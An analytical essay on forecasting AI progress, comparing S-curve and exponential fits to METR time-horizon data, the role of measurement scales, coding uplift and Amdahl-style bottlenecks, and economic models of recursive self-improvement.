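Here x is time, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-curve with a ceiling of 1, n is the number of technologies, and α, which must be at least 2, is the time between their midpoints. Ge and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds for f in three periods. Before time zero it grows like e^(nx), an ordinary exponential. From then until the last midpoint it behaves approximately like

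exp( −(α/2) × (n − x/α)² )

and after the last midpoint it stays between 1/4 and 1. In the middle period the percentage growth rate is about n − x/α, so it falls by one each time another technology passes its midpoint. With three technologies, growth runs at a rate of about 3, then 2, then 1, and then stops.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't match METR's data very well. The percentage growth of an S-curve only ever falls, and the same is true of a product of S-curves. METR's doubling time got shorter. The version that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data avoids this problem because it has a different form:

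horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without being trained to reason at length before answering, "reasoning" is what that training contributes, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The bracket equals 1 until reasoning models arrive. After that, its growth adds to the growth of the base, so the total can accelerate for a while. The fitted midpoint is 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

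When Ge and colleagues replaced the S-curves in this formula with exponentials, the average squared error rose from 204 to 2,875, which they take as support for S-curves. However, METR's plain exponential had an error of only 340, and it is essentially a special case of the exponential version, with γ₂ close to zero. A more flexible formula can't fit worse than its own special case if both are fitted to the measure they are scored on. Ge and colleagues fitted their formula to the models' success on individual tasks but scored it on horizons in minutes, so the large error reflects that mismatch at least as much as the shape of the curve.

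The paper's conclusion is more modest than the title of its ICML conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The February preprint's title is a question, and Ge and colleagues call their answer a competing hypothesis. They describe continued exponential growth as plausible and say that data alone can't rule out either view. The abstract of the ICML version still disclaims any rigorous forecast and says the aim is to show how fragile exponential forecasts are.

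METR argues against the S-curve because it sees no sign of a slowdown in its data. It also argues that small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings when only the left side of an S-curve is available. The formula above confirms this. If growth is three doublings from the midpoint, the ceiling is nine times the present level and the shortfall is 11%. If it is six doublings away, the ceiling is 65 times the present level and the shortfall is 1.5%. To tell these cases apart, an analyst would have to detect a difference of less than ten percentage points with measurements that can be off by a factor of two. This is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it also makes it hard to show that no ceiling is nearby.

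Later models provide a better test. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint. METR's measurements from around June 2025 were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 for Grok 4, so a midpoint at that time would imply a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. GPT-5's horizon is 55% longer on the new collection of tasks, so the ceiling there might be about five hours. The exponential forecasts in the table start from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025 and use METR's three doubling times.

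| | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025 | At most 5 hours | At most 5 hours |
| Doubling every 196.5 days | 6.8 hours | 14 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 9.4 hours | 28 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 15 hours | 77 hours |
| Measured | 12 hours (5 to 66) | About a working week |

The S-curve proved too low within weeks. The interval Lee reports for Opus 4.6 only just reaches down to the highest ceiling the S-curve allows. METR's estimate of a 289-minute horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was an earlier warning. It was published in December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint, but that model isn't among the 15. Including it wouldn't have settled the matter, because its interval began at 110 minutes.

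METR's original trend, with a doubling time of about seven months, also gave forecasts that were too low. The measurements for the two later models fall between the forecasts from the 131-day and 89-day doubling times. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is second-hand and rounded. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes both this figure and a current doubling time of about 3.6 months from a report by The Information.

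These results refute only one S-curve. The two-part version predicts almost the same horizons as METR's original exponential until about July 2026, and slower growth after that. Both predictions were too low by 2026, but a few months of data can't show whether growth has since passed a midpoint.

METR's tests also became less informative. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at the limit of what its tasks could reliably measure. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November raise that limit, but new tasks can change the trend, as they did in January. Naam's comparison of METR's trend with real research at OpenAI suggests that growth may be in one phase on tests and another in real work.

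### How successive technologies sustain a trend

Every technology has limits, but a new one can take over before the old one stops improving. The table below adds up the S-curves of three hypothetical technologies. Their ceilings are 10, 100 and 1,000, and their midpoints are in years 5, 10 and 15. Early on, each grows about 2.7-fold a year.

| Year | First technology | Second technology | Third technology | Total | Growth of total over five years |
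|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 5.7 | |
| 10 | 9.9 | 50.0 | 6.7 | 66.6 | 12-fold |
| 15 | 10.0 | 99.3 | 500.0 | 609.3 | 9-fold |
| 20 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 993.3 | 1,103.3 | 1.8-fold |

The total grows roughly tenfold every five years even though the first technology has almost stopped improving by year 10 and the second by year 15. The trend ends in year 20 only because there is no fourth technology. Someone who had studied only the first technology would have been right about its plateau but would have wrongly expected the total to level off too.

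*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* illustrates this with the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engines, from propellers to jets. Each generation improved until it neared its physical limits, then a better one replaced it. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

The essay and Ge and colleagues both describe technologies that individually level off but together produce what looks like an exponential, and both think the trend would end if new technologies stopped arriving. They disagree about what to expect when nobody can foresee the next technology. Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can answer this. The essay argues that anyone who predicts a plateau should either have an explicit model of what drives progress or assume that the trend will continue for about as long as it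 already has.

The second option is known as Lindy's law. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next s years is s / (T + s). The essay counts seven years of rapid progress since 2019, which gives a 22% chance of a change within two years. That change could be an acceleration as well as a plateau. The estimate is very sensitive to the starting date. The essay also says that one should count from the last change in the trend, and if Epoch AI is right that progress sped up in April 2024, T is about two years and the chance rises to 50%.

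The essay supports its scepticism about plateaus with a list of failed predictions. United Nations demographers kept expecting falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters kept expecting the growth of solar power to slow. The essay ranks the S-curve of Ge and colleagues first because the next model released was far above it. These examples show that a trend doesn't flatten just because it has lasted a surprisingly long time, but they can't show how often plateau forecasts fail, because the essay lists only failures. A fair test would also include failed forecasts of continued growth, such as 1960s predictions of ever faster airliners.

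A plateau in one technology family doesn't necessarily mean a plateau in AI. Phrase-matching translation software was nearing its limits when neural networks replaced it, and translation kept improving. If language models level off, coding might keep advancing with another method. Robotics might be unaffected if it depends mainly on other technology, or might stall if it had been relying on better language models to interpret instructions. One can't tell from the curve for language models which of these would happen.

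### What counts of papers measure

Some researchers have used counts of systems and publications to look for phases in the history of AI as a whole. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) modelled the cumulative number of well-known AI systems since 1950 as a sum of S-curves, one for each wave of interest in AI. They found three waves, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and mid-2024. They expect the present wave to fade around 2035 to 2040 unless there is a theoretical breakthrough.

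The sum of S-curves fits far better than a single S-curve or an exponential, with an AIC of 169 compared with 371 and 444. A formula developed for financial bubbles fits almost equally well, with an AIC only 0.3 higher. In that formula, growth usually gets faster and faster until a critical date, whereas the sum of S-curves eventually levels off. The record up to 2023 isn't enough to distinguish between the two.

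The date of the midpoint is also shaky. The data end in 2023, and the fit places the midpoint later than that. Jin and colleagues also fitted separate curves for systems from universities, companies and collaborations between them, and the latest of those midpoints is in late 2022. If all three groups are past their fastest growth, their total must be too, so the separate fits contradict the fit for the total unless some other group of systems makes up the difference.

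Jin and colleagues define the end of a wave by its distance from the midpoint of the S-curve. They write W for the curve's time constant (1/k in the formula above) and compute a length of time, σ = πW / √3. They say that a technology is growing during the σ years before the midpoint, maturing during the σ years after it, and saturating during the σ years after that. For the third wave, the midpoint is mid-2024 and σ is 7.9 years, so the wave ends in 2040, when the curve has reached 97% of its ceiling. The forecast is therefore only as accurate as the estimates of W and the midpoint.

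As a check, Jin and colleagues fitted S-curves to the cumulative number of AI preprints from 2008 to 2023. The overall midpoint was again in 2024. But a ceiling on a cumulative count means that additions stop, so the fit taken literally predicts that people will eventually write no more papers about AI. The midpoints for individual subfields are also revealing:

| Subfield | Midpoint of its papers |
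|---|---|
| Computer vision | Early 2022 |
| Language | Early 2022 |
| Software engineering | Late 2024 |
| Robotics | Early 2025 |
| Human-computer interaction | Late 2026 |

Paper counts measure attention, meaning how many people work in a subfield, how much money they have and what they think they can publish. If the counts measured ability, language technology would have made its fastest progress before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Attention can even move in the opposite direction to ability. Chess programs got much stronger while researchers were losing interest in them, and a subfield may produce many papers because its main problem is hard to solve.

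Smooth curves may not even describe attention well. In a 2026 study of 80,814 conference papers, research topics surged abruptly. A gradual S-curve fitted to an abrupt surge will date its start too early, and a forecaster who sees the surge may mistake a fashion for a technical breakthrough. Paper counts can still help predict where effort will go next, which matters because more effort on a subfield may speed up its progress later.

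### The choice of scale

Epoch's index has risen in a nearly straight line since 2024, while METR's time horizon has grown exponentially in the same years, often for the same models. One chart seems to show steady progress and the other an explosion. Yet Epoch's rule of thumb when it launched the index was that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. If E is a model's index and h its horizon, this means

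h = h₀ × 2^((E − E₀)/5)

where E₀ and h₀ are the values for some reference model. A rise of 15 points a year is then three doublings a year, or eightfold growth. The two charts show roughly the same history on different scales.

Some critics conclude that there is no good vertical axis for plotting AI ability. Each degree on a thermometer represents the same increase in temperature, but nobody has shown that each minute of time horizon, or each point on Epoch's index, represents the same increase in ability.

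Treating minutes of time horizon as units of progress leads to strange results. Opus 4.6's horizon is more than twice as long as Opus 4.5's, so one new version would count as a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The time people need for a task also seems to grow much faster than its difficulty. A mathematician may solve one problem in a minute and need a working month for another, but few would call the second problem 10,000 times as hard. If the time people need multiplies with each step in difficulty, models that master one more step every few months will have exponentially growing horizons. Employers pay for time, though, so a doubling may be a better measure of a model's added value to a business than of its added ability.

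Epoch's index has a different weakness. It assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve as capability rises, apart from differences in difficulty and slope. Another assumption could fit the scores about as well while stretching some parts of the capability scale and squeezing others. This would hardly change the order of the models, but it could turn a straight trend line into a curved one.

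This could matter for the apparent acceleration in 2024. Models that reason at length arrived that year, and so did many benchmarks that test reasoning. METR's scale joins a set of very short tasks to sets of longer ones. If scores on the newer benchmarks and longer tasks rise more for the same improvement in ability, both scales would show faster progress at about the time models moved from one kind of test to the other. The agreement between Epoch and METR is therefore weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, though the acceleration may still be real.

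Some claims about phase hold on any reasonable scale. Suppose x is one measure of ability and y = f(x) is another, where f is smooth and always increasing. The speed of progress on the second scale is

dy/dt = f′(x) × dx/dt

Ability is the same just before and just after a sudden break, so f′(x) is the same too, and if the speed doubles on one scale, it doubles on the other. This isn't guaranteed for gradual acceleration, because f′(x) changes as ability rises. Even for a sudden break, it holds only if the scale has no kink at that level of ability, and the doubt about 2024 is whether there was one.

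S-curves don't survive a change of scale. Rearranging the logistic formula gives

ln( L / (A − L) ) = k × (t − t₀)

so an S-curve is a straight line on a log-odds scale. On an ordinary logarithmic scale it slows down from the beginning and has no inflection point at all. The date of 6 June 2025 is therefore a claim about time horizons in minutes, and even a correct date wouldn't be the midpoint of AI ability. Levelling off depends on the scale as well. A system whose success rate goes from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99% is barely improving in percentage points, but its failures become ten times rarer at each step, which is the figure that matters to an airline.

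| Claim | Does it survive a change of scale? |
|---|---|
| The newest model is better than the last | Yes |
| No model has improved on the record for two years | Yes |
| The pace suddenly doubled in a given month | Yes, if neither scale has a kink there |
| Computer use reached a given level two years after coding | Yes, if both fields use the same scale |
| Progress is linear, or exponential | No |
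| Progress passed its midpoint in June 2025 | No |
| Progress is levelling off but hasn't stopped | No |

A forecaster can avoid much of the difficulty of choosing a scale by predicting something concrete, such as when a model will first complete half of a fixed set of month-long software tasks. METR and its critics can substantively disagree about that date whichever scale they prefer. The choice of scale matters again when forecasters use the shape of the software curve to predict progress in another field. If coding progress speeds up gradually when measured in minutes of task length, that is no reason to expect a gradual speed-up in the distance a car drives between interventions, because nobody knows how much of the curve's shape comes from measuring in minutes.

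## What does progress in coding say about AI research and other work?

AI companies use coding models to build their next models, whereas chess programs never helped anyone build a better translator. If better coding speeds up AI research, and that research improves systems of every kind, then progress in coding causes later progress elsewhere, and forecasters can use it as an early indicator.

### Coding as a leading indicator

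In the shared-driver model, this means that the driver's own pace depends on coding:

r_g(t) = r₀ + c × x_A(t − L)

Here r₀ is the driver's pace without help from coding models, x_A is the level of coding, measured in doublings, c is the extra pace that each doubling brings, and L is the delay before that extra pace arrives. For chess, c was close to zero. If c is well above zero for coding, even gains from special effort on coding will eventually benefit other subfields.

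Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the most ambitious version of this case. It considers an AI system that can do all the work of AI research. The developer could run far more copies of it than there are leading human researchers, and each improvement they found would make the copies more capable or cheaper to run. But ideas also get harder to find, which slows progress. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, and that this probably outpaces the growth in research effort needed to sustain it. If so, progress could keep accelerating even without new chips.

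Forethought discusses two obstacles. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments the copies can run, and training each new generation of models may take months. More efficient methods would shrink both the experiments and the training runs, so neither obstacle is necessarily insurmountable. But the argument assumes a system that can do all of AI research, and a model that writes excellent code may still be poor at choosing which experiments to run.

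### How the AI Futures Project dates an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, treats automated coding as a milestone on the way to automated research. It defines an "automated coder" as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The project's original method relies on METR's time horizon. The forecaster chooses the horizon that an automated coder would have and estimates how much effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better software) an AI model needs to reach it. A larger forecasting model of chips, staff and research then gives the date at which a developer will have that much effective compute.

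It is hard to say which horizon to choose, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 models will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It forecasts a 90% horizon of only hours or days on such tasks. A company could therefore have a model with a ten-year 50% horizon on these tasks and still need its engineers.

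The forecast is even more sensitive to the shape of the trend. The model's "doubling difficulty growth factor" sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. METR warns in a note on the limits of its method that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast date of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose an automated coder needs a horizon 15 doublings longer than today's, and the next doubling takes five months.

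| Each doubling takes | First three doublings | All 15 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 14 months | 3.3 years |
| The same time | 15 months | 6.3 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 17 months | 13 years |

After three doublings, the fastest and slowest paths are only three months apart, which is too close to distinguish with METR's measurements, since those can be off by a factor of two. Yet the final dates differ by a decade. METR accepts there is a good argument for the accelerating path, because an AI that could do everything people can would have an infinite horizon. But METR has little data on how the acceleration would go.

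For this reason the AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the project assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from the summer of 2026, an automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

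The next table changes one of his estimates at a time, using other values that the project mentions.

| Assumption | Time to an automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's three estimates | 21 months |
| Present uplift is 1.04 | 44 months |
| Present uplift is 4 | 13 months |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 months |

The threshold that causes such problems for time horizons hardly matters here, but the present level matters a great deal, and nobody has measured it well. The figure of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study that found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks these are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's own staff.

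The doubling time also depends largely on such surveys. Anthropic's staff put their uplift at 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and at 4 with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. The first figure is the median answer of 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. The project argues that consistent exaggeration wouldn't affect the growth rate much. That is fair, but a change in who answered or how they understood the question could affect it.

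A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods give similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason for somewhat more confidence. I give this agreement little weight because the same few people chose the parameters for all three, and the project concedes that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. The forecasts also assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible and that no government or company deliberately slows down. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR had changed its set of tasks.

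### The bottleneck objection

Even a perfect forecast of coding ability leaves open how much faster research will go. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a job that don't get faster limit how much faster the whole job can get. If coding takes 40% of a research team's time and becomes 10 times faster, the work takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the original time, so the team works about 1.6 times faster overall. Coding then takes up only about 6% of the remaining time, so doubling its speed again would make the whole only about 3% faster. A forecaster who used coding speed as a proxy for research speed would greatly overestimate the effect of that doubling. Even instant coding would make the whole only about 1.7 times faster than it was originally.

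Anthropic calls its own situation a textbook case of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, because Claude now writes so much code that human review has become the constraint. AI can also create new work. If checking the model's code takes an extra tenth of the original project time, the speed-up in the example drops from 1.6 to less than 1.4.

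The usual reply is that p doesn't stay at 40%. As models learn to design experiments, review code and interpret results, more of the work gets faster:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share is 10 times faster | Limit if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 100% | 10 | None |

The last few steps matter most, so research could speed up modestly for years and then abruptly. Researchers may also change how they work to do more of what has become easy, for example by running many small experiments instead of debating which one to run. The formula leaves this out because it holds the mix of tasks fixed.

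There is some evidence that p is rising. The AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the ability to choose what to try. But the test used tasks with verifiable answers, and taste probably matters most when nobody can check a choice for months. In any case, if the effect of AI depends on p, as the reply suggests, coding scores are the wrong series for forecasters to extrapolate, because they mainly reflect s.

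METR similarly argues in its note that doubling a model's time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. This is because a model that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, which take a person longer to fix. To convert a time horizon into a research speed-up, someone would have to measure how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking and coding by hand.

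### From code to software that people use

Bottlenecks are easier to study in ordinary software development, where every stage leaves a public record. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one who hadn't. They used the non-adopter's record from exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. As a check, they applied the same method to two non-AI tools and found very small effects.

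The tools were autocomplete (which suggests code as the developer types), agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows their combined effect.

| Output | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
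| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. To see what this implies, suppose a single stage combines code and human effort, with equal weights to begin with:

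output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. If there are several such stages in a row, a huge increase in the first leads to only a small increase in the final output.

The 180% average counts every developer equally, so it overstates the growth in total code. With the agents that work alongside people, the least active quarter of developers gained 217%, while the most active quarter gained 62%. The developers adopted agents in 2025, so the results mostly reflect tools older than this year's. The effect of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose sharply among its earliest users after a better model came out late that year, so the 30% may already be out of date, though commits may have risen too.

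The effect on how much people use new apps is smaller still. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they checked, with a sharp increase in Apple's App Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't grown in any of them. Either the additional apps aren't very good or people need time to find them. The study couldn't measure quality directly, and it leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where the gains could be larger.

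Other studies disagree even about the first stage. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a classifier to detect AI-written functions in the work of 160,097 developers. It estimates that AI writes 29% of the Python functions that American developers publish, but that this raised quarterly output, measured in code contributions, by only 3.6%. That figure is an average over all developers, including those who barely use AI, whereas Demirer and colleagues measured developers who had adopted a tool. In a randomised trial in 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR found that AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower. The tools have improved since, but benchmark scores were also rising fast during the trial.

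### Measurements from inside the AI companies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside AI companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up AI development. CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce published results by rerunning other people's research, illustrates the problem with benchmarks. Models went from reproducing about 20% of the results to saturating the test in 15 months, but nobody can work out from this how much sooner the next model will arrive.

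The internal evidence, by contrast, comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Merged code has at least passed review, but the GitHub study shows that a large increase in lines may mean little for finished work. Anthropic also compared its models with its researchers on decisions about what to do next in a project. Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This result is more relevant to p than any count of lines, although Anthropic chose the decisions and ran the comparison. OpenAI reports that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding models grew 100-fold in six months. That shows how much OpenAI values the models, but it measures an input to research rather than the results.

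Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, used such figures to ask whether AI's contribution to its own development is strong enough to keep progress accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

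The first is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. The third is about 6.5 when capability is measured on Epoch's index. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to make research effort about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

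To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported. The uplift was hard to distinguish from zero in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. The true figure should be lower still, since staff probably overestimate their uplift and human labour is only one input to research.

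The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that estimate, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, below the 9%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

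Forecasters can't tell from the speed of progress whether AI self-improvement is compounding. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number, similar to an epidemic's, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of models. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be very fast while the number is below 1 if the speed comes from another source, such as more chips.

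Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which are needed to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. This feedback loop could therefore accelerate coding, mathematics and other easily checked work while broad capabilities kept improving at their old pace, perhaps because they depend on data that nobody has collected. In the shared-driver model, the ratio b_B / b_A would then fall as coding accelerated, and a forecaster who relied on the old ratio would greatly overestimate progress in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, but they add that it could spread to broad capabilities later, for instance if a narrow system discovered how to make models learn from very few examples.

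Even a narrow acceleration might be short-lived. Suppose that training a model requires two processes whose compute requirements add up, and that AI can improve only one. Once that one needs almost no compute, the other accounts for nearly all of the total and progress stalls, as in Amdahl's law. Some processes also have little room to improve. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast.

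### The same benchmarks, different forecasts

Two people can agree on how fast coding scores will rise and still disagree by decades about when AI will match people at most work. Epoch AI's review of a survey run by the AI Digest at the start of 2025 illustrates this. The 421 respondents, mostly people early in their careers in AI, forecast where several measures would stand at the end of the year:

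| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

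Respondents' benchmark forecasts were good overall, though slightly too optimistic on the coding test. But they underestimated revenue by almost half. An outdated starting figure explains part of the error, but even if they had started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the twofold to threefold growth that many assumed would have given at most $19 billion. Benchmarks were therefore a poor guide to revenue. Critics of benchmarks usually expect real-world results to fall short of what the scores suggest, whereas here revenue exceeded the forecasts.

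People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others, but neither group was significantly more accurate. The review points out that someone who thinks benchmarks reveal less about real work can expect human-level AI to take decades without expecting slow benchmark progress. It gives this view of benchmarks as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Measurements of finished work could resolve such a disagreement, but more benchmark results can't. RE-Bench shows why these measurements are necessary, because its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many things happening at once.

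In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) points out that people still write their own emails, even though most take less than an hour and models with hour-long horizons write fluently. He went through emails he had received and found that a model would have lacked the information to answer them, such as what two people had said in an earlier conversation or what he wanted from a job. A better coding model wouldn't have this information either. To provide it, companies would have to record far more of what their staff say and do, which would cause privacy problems.

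Progress in coding need not overstate progress elsewhere. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that people who extrapolate from the tasks AI already does will underestimate how many kinds of task it does later. In 2013 the economists Frey and Osborne assumed that computers would do well only where a programmer could write down the rules. A few years later, when most successful systems classified or predicted things, economists described AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. A 2016 list of what AI could do, by the researcher Andrew Ng, didn't include programming, mathematics, answering questions or generating images, so someone extrapolating from it would have missed coding.

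Erdil applies the same criticism to the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models can affect 20% of tasks, 23% of those are profitable to automate, and automation cuts their total cost by about 15%. Multiplying these gives a gain of less than 1%. Erdil finds this estimate reasonable for a cheaper version of today's models, but he expects most of the future gains to come from tasks that AI can't yet do at all.

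Erdil accepts that extrapolation works better for the rate of progress on tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. For other tasks, he prefers to reason from how much computation and data the human brain needs. He thinks developers lack an algorithm as good as the brain's, and he assumes that finding one will take between the computation they have already used and 10^45 operations, an upper limit on what evolution could have used. If every power of ten in that range is equally likely, and developers use a thousand times more computation by 2030, they have roughly a 20% chance of finding it by then. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model. The estimate depends almost entirely on this equal weighting, for which he has no data, so it is a much weaker basis for predicting a date than any of the coding trends.
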